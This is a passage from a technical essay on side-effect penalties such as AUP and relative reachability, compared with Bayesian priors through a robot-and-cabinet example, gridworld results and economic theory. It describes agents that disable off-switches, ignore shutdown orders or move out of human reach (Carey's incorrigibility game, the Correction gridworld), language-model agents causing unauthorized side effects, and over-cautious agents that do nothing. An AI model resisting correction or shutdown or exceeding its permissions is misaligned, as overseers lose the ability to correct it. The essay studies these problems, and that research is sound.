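where $s'$ is the reference agent's state. The customer would have eaten the sushi by default, so tasks that need the sushi now count for nothing, whether or not the agent takes it. No policy can earn more of this reward than the default policy, because the default caps every term. The resulting incentives are those of relative reachability with inaction from the beginning as the baseline.

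Krakovna and colleagues prefer this baseline to the stepwise one because of cases like a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, because by then the vase would break by default. If the baseline runs from the beginning, the vase stays whole in the comparison world, so the robot gains by closing the door. However, this baseline again gives the robot a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues would address this by designing the task reward to reward every state in which the vase is safe.

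Krakovna and colleagues' proof that the baseline removes interference covers only deterministic worlds. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let the visitor do so on that occasion, and should avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times. The baseline should therefore be what would have happened on the particular occasion. A simulator can make this comparison by replaying the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to make it outside a simulator.

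They tested the method in small gridworlds, where the agent moves one square at a time:

- In Sushi, the agent can take the dish off the belt on its way to a goal.
- In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path.
- In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner where it is stuck for good or to the side.
- In the two coin worlds, it collects two or three coins among boxes that it may push into positions from which nobody can recover them. The coins vanish when it collects them, so the task always involves something irreversible.

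The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects elsewhere.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
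| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. Where it ran, it avoided every side effect, and with the baseline it also left the sushi alone. The neural network, which estimates the values of future tasks, was less reliable, but with three coins it still cut side effects to about a third.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ by trying values from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeping the highest at which the agent still earned the full reward for its task, or 90 per cent of it with the neural network. They did not derive it from any belief about the future, whereas a Bayesian would base it on how likely further tasks are and how much they matter. Their rule assigns the same weight to a robot with a hundred more jobs ahead and one about to be scrapped. The experiments therefore test which side effects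 an agent avoids when caution reduces its task reward little or not at all, but not how much reward it should give up for later tasks.

### When the true goal arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a penalty from a Bayesian problem. The problem is an assistance game, a model in which a human and an assistant work towards the same reward function but only the human knows what it is. The assistant has a prior over reward functions. The human reveals the true one in full at a random time that the assistant cannot influence, and the assistant gets no hints before then. A restaurant is in this position before the first customer orders.

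Once the assistant knows the goal, it should pursue it as well as it can, so the problem is what to do before then. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the reward in state $s$ averaged over the prior. Let $\bar V(s)$ be the expected attainable value, which is the best possible return from $s$ under each reward function, again averaged over the prior. If the human reveals the goal at step $t$, the expected return is

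$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)+\gamma^t\,\bar V(s_t)\Big].$$

The assistant can adapt its actions to the goal only from step $t$ onwards. Before then, only the average reward across possible goals counts. From step $t$, the average is over the best return for each possible goal.

Now suppose that from step 1 the human reveals the goal with probability $p$ at each step. The goal is still unknown at step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^i$, and the news comes at exactly step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^{i-1}p$. Weighting the rewards and attainable values by these probabilities gives

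$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i(1-p)^i\,\bar R(s_i)+\sum_{i\ge 1}\gamma^i(1-p)^{i-1}p\,\bar V(s_i)\Big].$$

The assistant cannot change its starting state, so the term for step 0 does not affect its choice. Dropping that term and multiplying the rest by $1-p$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 1}\big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i\,\big((1-p)\,\bar R(s_i)+p\,\bar V(s_i)\big)\Big].$$

This is the objective of an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $(1-p)\bar R+p\bar V$ and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The assistant no longer has to plan for the moment when it learns its goal, because $\bar V$ already includes the expected return from then on. Decision problems with hidden information are PSPACE-hard in general, so almost certainly no fast method solves them all, whereas ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved efficiently. Computing $\bar V$ still requires calculating the best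 return for each goal in the prior. Turner and colleagues point out that the basic future-task reward is approximately a special case, in which each possible goal is to be in one particular state.

To turn the reward into a penalty, divide it by $1-p$ and subtract the attainable value that a baseline policy would have had at the same step:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing})\big]-\bar V(s_i)\Big).$$

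Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the baseline would have led to. The agent now receives the average reward and is penalized for any loss of attainable value. If $p$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the coefficient on the loss is 0.111 and the new discount factor is 0.891.

The penalty has a coefficient of 0.111 and applies at every step for as long as the loss lasts. If an action permanently lowers attainable value by 1, the discounted penalties add up to 0.91. The loss starts to matter when the human reveals the goal, and the discounted probability of that is also 0.91.

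| Chance of learning the goal at each step, $p$ | Coefficient | Discount factor | Total charge for a permanent loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.891 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.98 |

The coefficient and the discount factor have to change together. If the designers used 0.111 but left the discount factor at 0.99, the charges would add up to 11, which is more than ten times too much relative to a one-off reward such as $B$.

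Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), identifies the weight $\lambda$ in AUP with this coefficient, the odds that the agent learns the true goal at any given step. But AUP penalises a loss only once, when the agent causes it, so with $p$ at 0.1 the matching weight would be nearer 0.91. The thesis also mistakenly has $\lambda$ growing without limit as $p$ approaches 0, and concludes that an agent should be more conservative if it expects correction to come later. The odds actually shrink to 0, so an agent that nobody will ever correct should just maximise the average reward.

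### The cabinet again

The cabinet's owner will certainly have news tomorrow, so the robot needs to consider only today's reward and tomorrow's expected attainable value. That value is 6 if the cabinet is still standing and 1.2 if it is gone. A robot that looks only at today's reward, but subtracts the difference of 4.8 as a penalty for breaking the cabinet, will break it when $B$ is above 4.8, which is the correct threshold. The robot with the single fixed goal also has the correct threshold under this penalty, since it compares $B+10-4.8$ with 10. But waiting helps that robot only if the designers change its reward after the owner's visit. Otherwise it will break the cabinet tomorrow whatever the owner says.

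A penalty can therefore be exactly right if it replaces the Bayesian calculation, but if designers add it to that calculation, the 4.8 is counted twice. Even as a replacement, the penalty covers only the part of the agent's uncertainty that somebody will later resolve. Turner and colleagues' formula uses the average reward $\bar R$, whereas AUP uses the reward that the designers assigned. Suppose the owner is never coming back and the chance that somebody needs the cabinet is 0.6. Breaking it is then worth −3.2 on average. Because the robot has nothing to learn, the correct coefficient is 0, so a robot whose assigned reward for breaking the cabinet is 10 will break it. To prevent this, the designers would have to correct the reward itself.

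### How AUP scored

Turner and colleagues used their criterion to grade AUP in two gridworlds. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. In Damage, a person paces back and forth and the agent can bump into them. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The agent's score for each true goal is the reward it has earned under that goal by step 10 plus the most it could still earn afterwards. A plain agent maximised the assigned reward for reaching a target square. The AUP agent also paid a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary goals. The penalty's weight was 0.01, a value that does not come from the theorem. Neither agent had access to the goals used for scoring.

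| AUP agent compared with plain agent | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, out of 1,000 random goals | 78% | 49% |
| Mean advantage on random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage on random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage on the true goal | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage on the inverse of the true goal | −2 | −20 |

Here the "true goal" gives a reward of 1 for being on the target square and subtracts 2 for the side effect, and the inverse reverses both signs. The large advantages on the true goal are weak evidence because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, AUP's designers built it to pass these cases. The small losses on the inverse are more interesting because they mean the agent would have given up little if people had turned out to want the reverse. On random goals, AUP was clearly better in Options. In Damage it did no better than the plain agent on a typical goal,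 and a few large wins account for the positive mean. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the results differ between the two worlds.

In a further test, they removed the absolute value from AUP's penalty. Under the formula as they write it, the agent is then penalized for gains in ability and rewarded for losses, which is the opposite of what their theorem prescribes. Before correction, it still behaved exactly like the AUP agent. If penalties with such different incentives lead to the same behaviour in these two worlds, the tests provide little evidence about which form is right.

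Turner and colleagues did not prove that AUP solves the assistance game, and they state that they have not derived any existing method as a solution. AUP also differs from the penalty in their theorem. Suppose the robot finds the key to a storeroom where it could put the cabinet. The theorem's penalty treats this new ability as a benefit, whereas AUP penalises it. The theorem's baseline, the world used for comparison, is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting its value lowers every policy's score equally and doesn't affect behaviour. AUP's baseline changes with the agent's position, and Krakovna and colleagues' baseline caps the value of each task, so either can change what the agent does.

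The theorem justifies a future-task reward without a baseline, which is the version that took the sushi off the belt. A Bayesian could reply that the problem is the prior, because an agent that gave proper weight to the customer's dinner would leave the dish alone. That seems right to me in theory, but it also means that a uniform prior over states is a poor substitute for knowing what people want.

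The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot affect when the human reveals the goal. Turner and colleagues warn that in practice an agent trying to keep its own abilities might prevent people from correcting it, or move out of their reach.

### Reading a taste for flexibility as belief

Economists have studied the link between options and beliefs from the other direction, by asking what a person who likes to keep options open must believe. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If she knows what she will want, a menu is worth as much to her as its best item, so a menu of soup and fish is worth no more than the better of the two alone. If she strictly prefers the menu with both to either one alone, she acts as though she is unsure of her future taste.

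Kreps assumes that she ranks all menus consistently and that a larger menu is never worse. He also assumes that if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. He proves that she then ranks menus as if she valued each menu $x$ at

$$V(x)=\sum_s\max_{b\in x}U(b,s),$$

where $s$ ranges over possible future tastes and $U(b,s)$ is the worth of item $b$ under taste $s$. The assumptions mention only her choices between menus, yet the result describes a person who has a list of possible tastes and expects to choose the best item under whichever one she turns out to have.

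The robot's menu for tomorrow is worth 1.2 if it can only break the cabinet, 0 if it can only keep it, and 6 if it can do either. Two possible tastes account for these values, with each payoff multiplied by the probability of its taste. For breaking, the products are 6 under one taste and −4.8 under the other, and for keeping, both are 0. The 6 could be a 60 per cent chance of 10 and the −4.8 a 40 per cent chance of −12, but they could equally be even chances of 12 and −9.6. A robot with the second set of probabilities and payoffs would rank every menu the same way. It would also make the same choice after hearing the neighbour's report, because the evidence multiplies each product by the same factor under either set. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) gives the general argument that any change in the probabilities can be offset by rescaling the payoffs.

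In Kreps's model, even the list of tastes is not unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones, and show that two lists with no taste in common can both account for this. They solve the problem by allowing menus to contain lotteries and requiring every future taste to obey expected-utility theory. The list is then essentially unique. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in a correction to that paper, give the exact conditions under which a person values menus by a sum of this kind with only positive weights:

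- she ranks all menus consistently;
- very small changes to a menu do not overturn a strict preference;
- she is not indifferent between all menus;
- mixing two menus with a third in the same proportions does not change which of the two she prefers;
- a larger menu is never worse.

The future-task reward without a baseline is a sum of this kind, with goals in place of tastes. An agent with such a reward can be described as having either a separate penalty or beliefs about its future goals, because it would act the same way under both descriptions until it learns its goal. The beliefs may still be foolish. If all states have equal weight, a workshop with the cabinet moved slightly to the left counts as a goal just as likely and important as any other.

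AUP's penalty for gains in ability does not fit this view, because it can make a larger menu worse than a smaller one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also cover people who sometimes prefer smaller menus, such as someone who wants a sweet snack kept out of reach because she expects to be tempted. In such cases, the formula gives negative weights to some future tastes. An agent that is only unsure of its later goals has no reason to refuse a free option, so designers who want AUP to penalize gains need another justification, such as discouraging the agent from evading shutdown.

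Separating probabilities from payoffs matters when designers want to check a penalty against the facts. They could find out whether people need old cabinets 40 or 50 per cent of the time, but the robot's ranking of menus fits either figure. Sadowski shows how a richer set of choices can identify the probabilities. A retailer does not yet know tomorrow's demand, and her contract with a supplier can offer different menus of quantities depending on a public index of consumer confidence. If high demand is more likely when confidence is high, the trade-offs she accepts between contracts reveal her probabilities, given the probabilities of the index. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, identify the probabilities by also using what people later choose from their menus.

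A designer who tunes $\lambda$ by trial and error has the same difficulty, because a given value could represent a high chance of correction with little at stake or a low chance with a great deal at stake. The designer could tell these apart using the discount factor in Turner and colleagues' theorem, which depends on $p$ but not on the stakes. Turner and colleagues concede that the prior over goals is hard to specify in practice, and suggest that existing penalties may lead to reasonable behaviour under many different priors. If they are right, designers who do not trust their prior would have a reason to use a penalty even when they could do the full Bayesian calculation.

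## The view that the penalty makes up for a wrong prior or model

The double-counting argument assumes that the agent's prior is right. Supporters of penalties often assume that designers will get something wrong and find out only after the agent has acted. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the reward function at once, but doing so does not repair the equipment.

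### Designing a reward by repeated correction

Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent follows the best policy it can find for that function, and the designers correct whatever went wrong. The aim is low regret, which is the difference between the most the agent could have achieved over all the rounds and what it did achieve, both measured by the correct reward function. A reversible mistake lowers the agent's score only in the round where it happens, while an irreversible one can lower it in every later round, even if the designers have by then got the reward exactly right.

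Turner and colleagues intend AUP to keep regret low by protecting the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals, and thereby the correct one, "even without knowing anything about it". This claim is stronger than the theorem about the assistance game supports, because in that game the agent's prior already covers the true goal. On this view, $\lambda$ can express the designers' doubt about the reward even when the agent has none, so an agent that is certain of a wrong reward can still behave cautiously.

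Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares the penalty to the one statisticians put on complicated curves, because a curve that passes through every point in a small sample usually predicts new points badly. Turner thinks an agent that fully optimizes an incomplete reward function similarly "overfits" the environment to it. He accepts that nobody would need the penalty if the agent had worked out people's preferences perfectly, so he does not dispute the double-counting argument for an ideal agent. A Bayesian could reply that a penalty on complicated curves often amounts to a prior that favours simple ones, and that designers who expect mistakes should put that expectation into the prior.

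Incomplete instructions are still a practical problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates 11 leading language models as agents on 201 office tasks. The models caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of runs that completed the requested task. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate still averaged 8.4 per cent on unambiguous tasks that contained a trap. These figures do not measure the effect of any remedy.

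### The cabinet with wrong beliefs

Suppose 0.6 is still the right probability that nobody needs the cabinet, so the robot should break it today only if $B$ is above 4.8. But the robot puts the probability at 0.9. It expects $B+7.8$ from breaking the cabinet today and 9 from waiting for the owner, so it breaks the cabinet whenever $B$ is above 1.2. A penalty of 3.6 for breaking it today raises this threshold to 4.8.

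A robot that puts the probability at 0.3 expects $B-5.4$ from acting and 3 from waiting. It acts only when $B$ is above 8.4, which is already too cautious, and any penalty makes it more cautious.

| What the robot believes | Acts today if $B$ is above | Penalty that corrects it | Threshold with a penalty of 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 that nobody needs it | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 4.8 | none | 9.6 |
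| 0.3 | 8.4 | a bonus of 3.6 | 13.2 |
| 0.6, but that the owner will have no news | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

A designer who had worked out the quasi-option value correctly might well choose a penalty of 4.8. That is more than the overconfident robot needs, but it still helps. If $B$ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 9.6, the penalty cuts this robot's average loss from 0.675 to 0.075, and any penalty below 7.2 is better than none. The same penalty of 4.8 raises the pessimistic robot's average loss from 0.675 to 1.2.

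Designers who do not know which way their robot errs therefore cannot treat a penalty as the safe choice. When $B$ varies evenly over a wide enough range, the average loss grows with the square of the error in the threshold, so the best single penalty equals the average amount by which the threshold is too low. The best penalty is zero if the robot is equally likely to believe 0.9 or 0.3, and 1.8 if it has a three-in-four chance of being overconfident.

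There are reasons to expect the errors to make the agent too reckless. Turner and colleagues quote a 2016 observation by Dario Amodei and others that a reward function that covers one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. If the designers forget something, the agent gives it no value and will sacrifice it for the smallest gain. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that the penalties also rely on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so that a large change is more likely to hurt than to help. This is true of most living rooms, but less clearly true of a workshop that its owner has asked a robot to clear out.

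A Bayesian might say that designers who know enough to choose a penalty of 3.6 also know enough to change the prior from 0.9 to 0.6. Changing the prior would also do more good, because it would correct the robot's decisions both today and tomorrow. Suppose the report comes from the neighbour, who is right 80 per cent of the time, instead of the owner. Even if the neighbour said that somebody needed the cabinet, the overconfident robot would still put the chance that nobody did at 69 per cent, and would break the cabinet tomorrow. Making it wait for a report that won't change its action gains nothing and loses $B$. If the penalty of 3.6 applied tomorrow as well, the robot would act on the neighbour's report, but it would act today without waiting whenever $B$ was above about 0.1, when the correct threshold is 2.64.

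The penalty is more attractive when designers suspect a mistake but cannot locate it. They may not know which of a thousand objects in the workshop the robot is wrong about, and setting a rough penalty on all irreversible actions requires much less knowledge than correcting a thousand probabilities.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on agents with incomplete rewards in five gridworlds. Two of them are Options, with its crate, and Damage, with its pacing person. The other three also give the agent an opportunity to do something unwanted:

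- In Correction, it can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- In Offset, it can put a vase back on a conveyor belt after earning its reward for rescuing it.
- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earns 1 for its task. If it does the unwanted thing, the experimenters subtract 2 from its score, but the agent never observes this subtraction.

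The penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.67 and the discount factor 0.996. An agent learned the auxiliary values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The main AUP agent then used these values to plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Turner and colleagues compared it with several variants and with relative reachability.

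| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
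| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Offset and Interference test for bad incentives that a penalty can itself create, which is why the agent with no penalty passes them. The failures in Offset come from the inaction baseline. (Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability passes if it does not discount.)

AUP without planning fails Correction because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. If the agent disables the off-switch now, it can collect 250 in discounted reward. If it does nothing for one step and then disables the switch, it can still collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore based on a difference of 1, although an agent that stayed idle would be shut down, which makes the real difference about 250. The planning agent avoids this error by projecting both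 choices several steps ahead, assuming that it stays idle after the first step.

The results also depend on $\lambda$. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals and receives a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. Finishing the task is then worth $1-\lambda$, so the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1. If $\lambda$ is very small, the agent pushes the crate into the corner again. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner later said on the podcast AXRP that he would expect competing firms to loosen such a limit too far if the systems were very advanced.

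The most surprising finding is that five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues conclude that these abilities tend to rise and fall together, which their argument about protecting an unknown goal requires. The evidence comes from worlds with a few dozen states.

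These experiments isolate one kind of mistake, an incomplete reward, because the planning agents have a perfect model of the world. The agent without a penalty is also certain of its reward, so the results show that AUP improves on a naive agent, but not that it would improve on a Bayes-adaptive agent with a somewhat wrong prior. Researchers have tested agents with wrong priors on risky bandits, which are simple repeated gambles, but they used a cautious decision rule as the remedy instead of a penalty.

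### Mistakes about goals

A penalty can compensate for a mistake only if the mistake does not also distort the penalty. AUP's penalty does not use the assigned reward, so an error in that reward does not distort it, but other errors do.

| Mistake | In the workshop | Does it distort the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| The prior leaves out the true goal | The robot is certain that nobody needs the cabinet | No |
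| The agent misreads evidence about goals | It takes "keep it" to mean "break it" | No |
| The agent is wrong about how the world works | It thinks it can rebuild the cabinet for free | Yes |
| The agent has overlooked an outcome | The cabinet holds something nobody thought of | Partly |
| The agent does not expect correction | It thinks the owner will have no news | Not for the cabinet, but it can for an off-switch |

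Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly an agent can behave when its prior leaves out the true goal. In a setting close to an assistance game, the agent knows the human's reward function except for one parameter, $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the agent believe that the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$.

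With the sign error, the agent rates the risky action above the safe one whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. It can still learn about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule, but this won't change its choice. In the 5 per cent of cases with both the sign error and $\theta=1$, the result is −50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human advises.

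Carey then adds a shutdown button. The button makes no difference if the agent can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty agent sees no reason to. If separate code forces the agent to obey, the human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the agent does something else, and the game is worth 0.9. This fails if the agent can avoid the places where the button works. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on a whole prior being free of errors. Turner and colleagues cite this result in AUP's favour, since AUP does not need a correct description of people's possible goals.

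Carey does not consider a penalty, but in this game it would have to exceed 27 to make the faulty agent choose the safe action, because that agent expects 28 on average from the risky one. Every agent would then choose the safe action, and the game would be worth 1. But a designer who did not know about the sign error would have no reason to set the penalty that high, because a correctly programmed agent never gains more than 1 by taking the risk. In the gridworlds, a weight of 0.67 was enough because the task reward was never more than 1. An error in the reward does not distort AUP's penalty, but the error can easily outweigh the penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of an AUP-like penalty as losses occur, though they acknowledge that this is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

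Even a large enough penalty may only give people time to correct the reward. On AXRP, Turner agreed that AUP assumes an agent that people can correct, since otherwise it will keep pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal.

Waiting for evidence can do harm if the robot misreads it. Suppose the robot reads the owner's answer backwards. It will then keep the cabinet if nobody needs it and break it if somebody does, so waiting is really worth $0.4\times(-12)=-4.8$. Breaking the cabinet today is worth $B+1.2$, which is better whenever $B$ is above −6. A penalty that applies only today makes this robot wait more often and so do worse. A penalty above 10 on both days would at least stop it from breaking the cabinet.

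### Mistakes about how the world works

An agent has to predict what its actions will do in order to calculate how well it could pursue an auxiliary goal. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks it can rebuild the cabinet for free. It expects $B+6$ from breaking it today and 6 from waiting, so it breaks the cabinet whenever $B$ is above 0. Relative reachability does not help, because states with an intact cabinet are still reachable in the robot's model. A penalty of 4.8 that the designers fixed by hand would work, because it does not depend on the model.

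*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves how far a mistake of this kind can mislead a planner. The planner estimates the time it takes to get from one situation to another. Suppose the estimate is symmetric, so that the way back always seems to take as long as the way there. If two possible futures of a plan diverge at some point and one ends in an irreversible outcome, the planner counts that outcome as adding at most the estimated time to get back plus twice the remaining length of the plan. By symmetry, the estimated time to get back is no more than the remaining length, so the total is at most three times the length of the plan. The true loss is the whole episode, however long it lasts. The planner may therefore prefer a route that risks disaster to a safe route that takes longer.

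Relative reachability would go wrong in the same way. If the agent can break a vase in one step, a symmetric model implies that it can restore the vase in one step. With a reachability discount of 0.99, the loss for the state it has just left is then 0.01 instead of the correct 1. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to agents that cannot observe everything, and counts an off-switch as working if the agent reaches an "off" state after waiting and then receiving the human's order. An agent with a wrong model of the switch would presumably misjudge whether it works.

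Carey describes a subtler case, in which the agent cannot tell two actions apart. The human always chooses the better of the two, but the agent's model treats them as one action, and whenever the agent tries to perform it, it performs the worse one. The model would score perfectly on a test of predicting the human's choices. If the better action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every order to shut down. A penalty computed from the same model would assign both actions the same value.

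An agent can avoid relying on a model by learning the auxiliary values from experience, as AUP without planning does, but it then has to break some things to learn how much breaking them lowers those values. Turner's 2018 post lists inaccurate models as an open question and suggests that an agent with a terrible model is unlikely to have a large impact, provided that designers keep it away from powerful tools at first. That seems reasonable for an agent that is wrong about everything, but less so for a competent robot whose only mistake is thinking that cabinets are easy to rebuild.

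The agent's forecast of what people will do is also part of its model. The robot that expects no news from the owner needs a penalty of exactly 4.8, and its mistake does not affect the penalty, because the cabinet is equally broken whatever the owner says. With an off-switch, a mistaken forecast can make the penalty too small. AUP penalizes an agent for disabling the switch because it would otherwise lose its abilities at shutdown, so the penalty is small if the agent thinks shutdown is unlikely. In an example in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent with this mistaken belief leaves the switch alone because it has nothing to gain from disabling it. When the human starts to prepare the switch, the agent realizes that shutdown is coming, and the penalty becomes large enough to stop it from interfering. The example works because the human's extra turn warns the agent and because the agent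 had no reason to disable the switch earlier.

### Outcomes that nobody foresaw

A prior covers only the outcomes that somebody has thought of. Economists have used this limitation to defend the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a possibly harmful action. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret the principle as a rule of thumb for decision makers who have limited reasoning ability and may face unfavourable surprises.

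A person may have reason to take precautions against something she has never thought of. In the companion paper *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2013), Grant and Quiggin show that under the standard logical account of belief, she cannot believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. But she can find the possibility well supported by induction, from her own past experience and from the limited awareness she sees in others.

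Suppose earlier robots destroyed something in one clear-out in ten for a reason nobody had listed, with an average loss of 20, and waiting a day would have prevented it. This record supports a penalty of 2 for breaking the cabinet today, although nobody can say what the next surprise will be. A Bayesian could add "something else goes wrong" to the list of outcomes, with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 20, and the penalty would then count the same loss twice. But the agent would not know what evidence might warn of the problem or how to respond, so in practice the new entry would have almost the same effect as the penalty.

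The record has to show that surprises mostly come from acting and are mostly bad. Waiting can bring surprises too, as when a roof leaks on a cabinet that the robot could have cleared away. AUP and relative reachability measure only abilities and states in the agent's model, so they cannot directly measure an unforeseen loss. They may still prevent one by accident, because breaking the cabinet also closes off many states that are in the model.

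### Whether the auxiliary goals are a prior

If designers choose the auxiliary goals, they may in effect be specifying a prior. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a version of this objection to Turner. People care about the temperature and pressure of air but not about the position of each molecule, so a penalty based on random goals about molecules would protect the wrong things. Turner replied that designers should express the auxiliary goals in the same terms as the task reward, which will usually refer to objects and their features. He agreed that, at least for modest uses, this choice of terms is the part of human values that AUP needs.

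So AUP does need some prior knowledge, but much less than a full prior over goals. If the same kinds of damage make nearly all goals harder to achieve, it matters little which goals the designers pick. That would support Turner and colleagues' suggestion that penalties can work under many different priors.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested this in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The experimenters also measure how much it disturbs other patterns, which does not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal. Its reward was the output of a neural network trained to compress what the agent saw into one number. Across four tasks, AUP's side effects were between 28 and 75 per cent of those from the same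 training method without a penalty. AUP earned more task reward in two tasks, about as much in one and less in the other.

The choice of goal mattered, however. When the experimenters replaced the learned number with a random combination of the pixels, the penalty roughly halved side effects in one task but reduced them only slightly in the others. Adding goals did not help either, and AUP did poorly with more than two, although extra goals had made it safer in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that more complex auxiliary goals were harder for the agent to learn. The problem may therefore be badly estimated values more than badly chosen goals. Either way, designers cannot assume that any random set of goals will work.

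The baseline also contains assumptions about the world. AUP treats doing nothing as the safe course, but as Lindner and colleagues point out, doing nothing at the wheel of a car on a motorway will probably cause a crash. They also describe a problem that gets worse as the agent's model improves. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement eventually changes the weather, and an agent with a good enough physics engine can predict many such changes. If the penalty counts them all, the agent does nothing. If the designers lower $\lambda$ until the agent acts again, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage. To avoid this, the designers must build some information about what people value into the penalty, so that it distinguishes a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

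## The view that caution belongs in the decision rule

Some researchers agree that designers cannot rely on an agent's prior, but they would keep the reward unchanged and change how the agent chooses. An agent that maximises expected reward averages over its hypotheses, so a disaster to which it gives a very low probability hardly affects its choice, even when that probability is badly wrong. Under the maximin rule, the agent finds each plan's lowest expected reward across a set of hypotheses and chooses the plan with the highest such minimum.

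### Averages and worst cases

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses, that somebody needs the cabinet and that nobody does, and assigns no probability to either. If it breaks the cabinet today, the worst case is $B-12$. If it waits for the owner's news, the worst case is 0, because it will leave the cabinet standing if somebody needs it. The maximin robot therefore acts today only if $B$ is above 12. The correct threshold is 4.8, given a 0.6 chance that nobody needs the cabinet.

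The robot waits because it refuses the gamble, and this caution has nothing to do with learning. If the owner had no news, the robot would leave the cabinet alone tomorrow as well, and the worst case of waiting would still be 0. Because the news doesn't change the worst case, a quasi-option value calculated from worst cases would be zero.

The set can also be a range of probabilities. If the robot knows only that the chance that nobody needs the cabinet is between 0.3 and 0.9, both acting and waiting look worst at 0.3. It therefore acts only if $B$ is above 8.4, like the pessimistic robot that believed the chance was 0.3.

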